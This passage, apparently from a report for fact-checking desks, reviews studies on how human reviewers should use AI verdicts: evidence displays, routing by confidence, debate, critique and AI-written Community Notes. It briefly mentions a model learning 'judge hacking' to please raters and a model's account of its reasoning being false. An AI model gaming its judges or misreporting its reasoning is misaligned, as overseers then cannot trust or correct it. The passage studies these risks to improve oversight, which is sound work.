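To find out what reviewers should see, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table gives the accuracy of single reviewers on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What reviewers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
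|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

The quotations were usually a couple of sentences long, and software had confirmed that they were word for word. They helped reviewers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, reviewers did much worse than people without help. This over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

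Reviewers who saw search results without selected quotations were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than with no help. The AI apparently helped by finding the relevant passage. Reviewers also over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall judgment with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw only the judgment, the drop in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

Reviewers over-relied on the AI when they saw its reasoning and judgments, even though the instructions included several warnings that it could be misleading. They still did so in another version that offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

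One group saw a simple debate, with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These reviewers didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw evidence. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. The debate also contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and some reviewers may have ignored it.

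*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. In the experiment, 80 crowdworkers judged difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Their accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with ten retrieved passages and 74% with a GPT-3.5 explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages. People who saw both were right 43% of the time, so adding the passages only partly offset the effect of a wrong explanation.

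Explanations were quicker to read, though, taking about a minute per claim compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. In the DeepMind experiments, every kind of help made reviewers slower, and evidence slowed them more than some of the other displays did. A desk that shows evidence should allow for longer reviews.

### Getting reviewers to read the evidence

Evidence helps reviewers only if they read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two documents in the same window. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation.

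People accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure, even though fewer people opened all the evidence when explanations were shown. This supports hiding explanations less strongly than the DeepMind result does. But the evidence was unusually easy to open, which may have limited any harm from the explanations. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A desk should therefore put the passage on the reviewer's screen instead of relying on a link. It should also name the source. The documents in the experiment didn't name theirs, and some participants took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable.

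A reviewer who opens a source has not necessarily checked the claim independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but over-reliance on the chatbot persisted. Some participants checked the answer with the same chatbot that had given it.

The order in which reviewers see the AI's verdict and the evidence may also matter. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even wrong ones. A reviewer who already knows the AI's verdict may look mainly for evidence that supports it, and can usually find some.

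This is a good reason to have reviewers decide before they see the verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision could reduce over-reliance. Other ways of prompting people to think have done less well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that asked people to consider an AI plan's assumptions or what would happen if something changed. None made people significantly more accurate at spotting errors than having no prompt.

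### When people trust the AI too little

People can also reject good advice. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI whenever it was confident. The researchers attribute this mainly to the participants' overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

This result seems to contradict DeepMind's because the two studies differed in what people saw and which cases they judged. The DeepMind reviewers too readily followed the AI's detailed reasoning on sentences where it was often wrong. In the other study, participants saw only a probability and too often ignored it when it was reliable. Routing reduces both problems because people judge only the cases where the AI isn't confident, and they don't need to see its verdict on those.

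Confident estimates also reduced effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave even odds. A reviewer who sees "98% confident" on a check may well approve it after a quick look, so the desk would get little value from the review.

A more accurate AI can still mislead people when it is wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but seeing its answers didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact-checks by people did. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reported better results with a live chatbot that could search the web, but the chatbot's wrong verdicts still significantly influenced what people believed.

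### Practice changes what helps

The DeepMind raters improved as they did more of the work. In a later round, single raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included reasoning, judgments and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

Routing itself still worked. With majority votes from the practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

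The later round also casts some doubt on how much the evidence contributed to the 91.3% result. The run that produced it allowed people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from an earlier group, so practice probably explains some of the increase from 71.3% to 84.5% on the doubtful sentences. The comparison between separate groups in the same round, 67.3% against 73.3%, is a fairer estimate of how much the evidence helps inexperienced reviewers.

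Professional fact-checkers may resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, but none of these experiments tested professionals. In interviews with Warren and colleagues, professionals said they wanted to see each step of a tool's reasoning, the kind of display that misled the crowdworkers. They might read it more critically or be misled too.

The nearest evidence from professionals comes from other fields. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which factory workers inspected electronic products and radiologists examined chest X-rays. Some saw only an AI score, while others also had a heatmap that let them check the AI's prediction. Those who also had the heatmap performed better. But a heatmap shows an expert which part of an image to examine, so it is closer to a quotation than to an argument for a verdict.

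Reviewers' education may also matter. In *CANDY* (2025), 48 people in four groups checked Chinese misinformation with help from an AI model. On claims from after 2023, accuracy ranged from 74.3% in the group with the least education to 82.7% among master's students, while the model alone scored 71%. Each desk should test its own staff, because one group's results are a poor predictor of another's.

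### Mistakes that people and AI share

Routing can't help much with claims that both the AI and the reviewer misjudge. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 people with university degrees as they checked an article about the film industry. A browser extension offered them an automatic check, a chatbot, the raw data and a chart-building tool. The researchers had planted six claims in the article and compared 79 verdicts with their own.

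| The researchers' verdict | Number of verdicts | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Most of the mistakes on misleading claims came from one sentence, which combined a correct fact (dramas had the highest average rating) with a misleading conclusion (audiences universally prefer serious storytelling). Both the AI and the participants tended to check the number and accept the conclusion. Participants could see the AI's verdict before choosing their own, so they may have made some of the same mistakes because they followed it.

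The AI's confidence ratings averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all verdicts, so they did not help identify errors. The study is small and used GPT-4.1, an old model, but a desk could reasonably send every claim about causes, comparisons or missing evidence to an experienced checker, however confident the AI is.

The participants also used charts to audit the AI. On 55 occasions, they opened the chart tool after the automatic check had finished, and they sometimes overrode its verdict because of a chart they had built themselves. Building a chart tests the claim against the data, unlike asking a second chatbot. But people who found charts difficult had to rely on AI tools they trusted less. A desk that checks many statistical claims should teach its reviewers to work with the data.

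### A procedure for the desk

A desk can use full routing for work such as background reading, where it checks only a sample of the accepted answers (level 3). It shouldn't publish verdicts that way, because nearly 8% of the accepted answers in the DeepMind study were wrong. For verdicts, every check still needs a reviewer, and the desk can assign a second one or allow more time when confidence is low. None of these experiments tested that use of confidence, so the desk should try it on closed cases first.

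1. Set the threshold. The desk chooses it from closed cases, with separate figures for each language, and sends contested or easily faked claims to people regardless of confidence. Two experiments with crowdworkers support routing, but neither tested it against deliberate deception.

2. Show the evidence first. The reviewer sees the claim, the exact quotations, their sources and the surrounding text, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The studies by Jain and colleagues and Si and colleagues support this for inexperienced reviewers. With practised ones, evidence didn't improve accuracy, but it did no measurable harm either. The AI may have selected the wrong passages, so the reviewer should also run at least one search of their own.

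3. Record the reviewer's judgment before revealing the AI's. The reviewer gives a written reason for any change made afterwards. Earlier research supports deciding first, though not specifically for professional fact-checkers. The record also lets the desk measure over-reliance once it knows the right answers. If reviewers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, the desk should stop showing them the AI's verdict.

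4. Plant errors. The desk keeps planting occasional errors, as it did when testing the tool, to measure how many reviewers catch. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. Somebody must keep a list and remove every planted error before publication. Litvak's test shows that planted errors can measure detection, but the experiments in this section didn't test whether planting them makes reviewers more careful.

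5. Audit the accepted answers. A more experienced checker investigates a random sample from the beginning, without seeing the AI's answer. If 15 of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 12%. The case for auditing comes from the 125 unseen errors in the DeepMind study, which did not test an audit. If the error rate is too high, the desk raises the threshold or stops accepting that kind of answer.

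6. Limit the day's work. At 15 minutes a review, two reviewers with 12 hours between them have time for 48, but only 35 of those can be real checks if they also handle three planted errors and five half-hour audits. These experiments didn't test a daily limit, so the desk should watch whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a shift. If the queue is longer than the limit, the remaining checks wait. Lowering the threshold to clear the queue would only move the mistakes to where nobody looks.

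The desk should retest after every change of model, and compare the AI with its reviewers every few months as the reviewers gain experience. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than accepting every AI answer. However, anyone could check those statements on Wikipedia, and reviewers can contribute more when they have information the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the early oversight experiment by Bowman and colleagues and concluded that such information had probably contributed to its good results. In the Dorvana case, a reviewer's hour may be better spent phoning the pharmacy than rereading web pages the agent has already found.

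## Debate, critique and crowd rating as checks on AI verdicts

Reviewers can't realistically redo some of the checks they are asked to approve. For example, an agent might read 60 documents in three languages and conclude that an airstrike caused the explosion in Dorvana, and a reviewer might have 15 minutes to approve or reject that verdict. Researchers who study scalable oversight suggest using AI to help the reviewer, through debate, critique or decomposition. The social network X instead relies on volunteers to rate corrections written by AI.

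### Two models argue before a judge

In a debate, one model argues that an airstrike hit the market and another argues that it didn't. They can answer each other's points for a few rounds, and then a person decides. The method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes that a false case is harder to defend than to attack. If one model cites the hospital's "14 dead", its opponent can point out that the hospital was counting deaths since Monday.

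Debate fails when the judge finds the false case more persuasive. It also works poorly when the evidence supports only "unproven", because neither debater has a reason to say so.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim true or false, questioned two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and judged the claim again. In a comparison called consultancy, they questioned a single copy, which argued for the right answer about half the time. In both versions, the models could use reference sources.

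Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate ended 15 points ahead of consultancy among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

Consultancy did badly because a single persuasive model can persuade people to give up a correct answer. About half of those who began with the right answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the wrong one. But this consultant was wrong half the time, and a desk wouldn't knowingly use such an adviser. The published figures imply that people ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If people responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right in more than about 70% of cases would have beaten debate. Debate is therefore most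 attractive when nobody knows how reliable the model is, or when it may be trying to mislead.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again brought no improvement. Even after debate, people chose the wrong one of two statements more than four times in ten. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy.

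Results were mixed when weaker models judged the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A desk that wants to save time by using a cheaper model as the judge should test that model first.

### Why it matters who has the evidence

Debate did best in early experiments where the judge couldn't see the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains.

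This is probably because a debater who can see a text hidden from the judge will quote whatever the opponent left out, so the judge sees the decisive lines. When the judge already has the text, debate adds only arguments, and a judge who couldn't assess the text may not be able to assess those either. In the COVID-19 experiment, the consultant also had sources, so access to evidence doesn't explain the whole result. Having someone with a reason to present the other side probably mattered too.

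A reviewer with 60 unread documents is in a similar position to the judges who couldn't see the passage. Debate might help, but the agent could also supply the strongest quotations for and against its verdict. In the DeepMind experiments, reviewers did better with plain evidence than with a simple debate.

### A second model looks for flaws

In critique, a second model reads the agent's check and its sources, then lists the flaws it finds. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might need an hour to notice that the agent dropped "since Monday" from the hospital's statement, but only seconds to confirm it once the critic has quoted the line.

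An AI critic can miss a flaw, and the reviewer may then take the lack of criticism as approval. It can also invent flaws. CriticGPT, an early system, looked for errors in AI-written code. Jain and colleagues, summarising results that McAleese and colleagues published in 2024, report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Elasky and colleagues tested a combination of critique and debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge did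 much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion.

Letting the models reply to each other did not measurably improve the results, so one critique may be enough. But the study tested only five pairings, and software could check the answer to every task. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for less clear-cut questions, such as what caused an explosion. An investigative desk can test this by running a critic on closed cases, counting the real and invented flaws it reports, and checking whether reviewers open the passages it cites.

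### Splitting the verdict into steps

Decomposition splits a verdict into claims that a person can check separately. For Dorvana, these might be that an explosion occurred beside the market, that the metal fragment came from a bomb, that the air force uses such bombs, and that an aircraft was overhead. The DeepMind rater worked this way, though its results don't show how much the splitting helped.

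The method works only if the pieces together establish the verdict. All four pieces could be true even if a gas tank exploded and the fragment was left over from an earlier strike. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the verdict could be wrong even if every piece is true.

As in monitoring, small errors add up. If each of eight pieces has a 98% chance of being right after review, and the errors are independent, all eight will be right only about 85% of the time.

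### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes are short corrections that appear under posts on X. Volunteers propose them and rate one another's, and an algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It treats each rating (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) as approximately

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a general baseline and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's outlook, fᵤ, and the note's, fₙ, lie on a scale that roughly follows left and right in politics, so their product accounts for approval that comes from a shared outlook. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further tests.

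The algorithm also pulls iₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings. To be shown, a note with ten ratings needs an average rating of about 0.76 after subtracting the baseline, the rater's generosity and the shared outlook, while a note with 50 ratings needs only 0.47. This protects against a handful of friendly raters, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen, and only about 9% of proposed notes are shown.

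The method assumes that people with opposing views will rarely agree on something false. They might if both sides share a misconception, or if nobody has the knowledge to spot the error. Partisans can also keep a true note from appearing. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers quickly wrote about the claims, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none of the notes passed.

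### AI takes over much of the writing

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which its developers, Miller, Baxter and colleagues, describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It uses two versions of the Grok model to research posts that users have questioned and to draft notes on them. Other models reject drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful. After submission, the system deletes notes whose early ratings are poor.

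AI's share of the notes grew quickly, according to the developers, the news site Indicator and *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the think tank R Street Institute.

| Source and period | AI writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | All | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Indicator, first three weeks of May 2026 | The eight most productive | Not given | 50.3% |
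| Miller and colleagues, June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% |

In May, Indicator described the accounts as anonymous bots. By October, DiResta had found that X itself ran the six dominant ones. X therefore writes about half of the corrections that readers see on its platform, although volunteers still choose which ones appear.

AI has increased the supply of notes more than it has shortened the wait for ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose 86% after AI writers arrived. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed notes. But the R Street Institute found that raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on AI notes, against 6.3 hours for notes by people. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours between a post and its note, by which time most people who will see the post have already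 seen it.

According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard examined before the midterms had no Community Note.

### Helpful is not the same as accurate

People usually cite a 2024 study for the accuracy of Community Notes. It found that about 97% of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The study predates AI note writers and covers one subject with plenty of good sources.

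The best field test of AI notes measured raters' opinions of them. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had their own system write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average. When raters had reservations about a note, they marked it "incorrect" about equally often whether AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. They called AI notes unnecessary more often, frequently because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion.

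In Li and Bakker's test, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. The R Street Institute found the opposite across the platform, with 18.0% of AI notes shown and 8.9% of human notes. The gap in Li and Bakker's test probably reflects timing, because on posts that had both kinds, most of the human notes came first and so collected more ratings.

None of this is an audit of accuracy. Raters can call a note helpful without opening its sources, so their approval is weaker than the level 2 check it resembles. This is more worrying for the Community Writer, because its developers trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful. Such a model may learn to write accurate notes, or notes that only look accurate to raters. Debate researchers call the second outcome "judge hacking". Experienced fact-checkers could test for it by checking a random sample of published AI notes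 against primary sources.

### What fact-checkers think of it

Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers, one of whom called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Some follow the notes to see which claims are spreading, though one fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw any. Others complained that notes appear too late, that nobody knows who writes them, and that politically motivated users have too much influence.

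Interviewees thought AI could draft notes, find earlier fact-checks and combine several people's contributions. They also expected it to invent sources and misread local context, and wanted people to supervise it. Based on these interviews, Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort the posts, volunteers handle simple cases such as old photographs with new captions, and professionals investigate contested or dangerous claims.

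The interviews ended in September 2025, the month X admitted its first AI writer, so most of the fact-checkers were judging a plan. They also have a stake in the outcome, since Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with a similar system. But later evidence supports their view that notes depend on professional work. In Li and Bakker's test, 3.9% of AI notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. Many official websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's bot often has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish what an election official has already said.

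### When two models make the same mistake

Debate and critique both use a second model to expose the first one's errors. This is difficult if both models make the same errors. In both debate experiments, the opposing debaters were copies of one model. One copy can be prompted to argue against the other, but it can't cite a fact that the model hasn't learned and can't find.

Suppose two models each correctly judge whether a claim is true or false 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of claims and be wrong on 1.2% of those. If each model shares half of its errors with the other, they will agree on 90% of claims and be wrong on 5.6% of those. In the second case, an editor who treats agreement as independent confirmation would underestimate the risk of error more than fourfold.

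It is uncertain how much current models' errors overlap on news claims. Carro and colleagues provide indirect evidence of overlap, since none of their methods for combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy, while a weighted vote among people did. As with translations, choosing models from different companies may not help much, because the models may share training text and sources. Gathering new evidence, such as by calling the pharmacy in Dorvana, is a better safeguard.

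### What carries over to the oversight of AI

Investigators' habits are useful to people who supervise AI on other work. An overseer can ask for checkable intermediate products, such as a quotation, a calculation or a test result, instead of a finished argument. Independent sources help for the same reason they help in Dorvana. A record of each step lets someone later find where a mistake began. But GeoRC showed with geolocation that a model's own account of its reasoning may be false, so the record should come from the software that ran the searches and tools.

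Investigators can often learn the truth later, when a hospital opens its register, a soldier talks, or a second video appears. The desk can then correct the article and calculate how often its reviewers were wrong. Some cases are never resolved, but enough are to test the process. People overseeing an AI that is better than they are at designing experiments or writing security software may have no comparable set of resolved cases. Every experiment described here used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so success on them may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer yet.

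The consequences of a mistake also depend on how the verdict is used. A wrong verdict misleads readers until someone corrects it. When developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model, approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. Judging also gets harder as the supervised model improves. Elasky and colleagues cite tests of four oversight methods by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.
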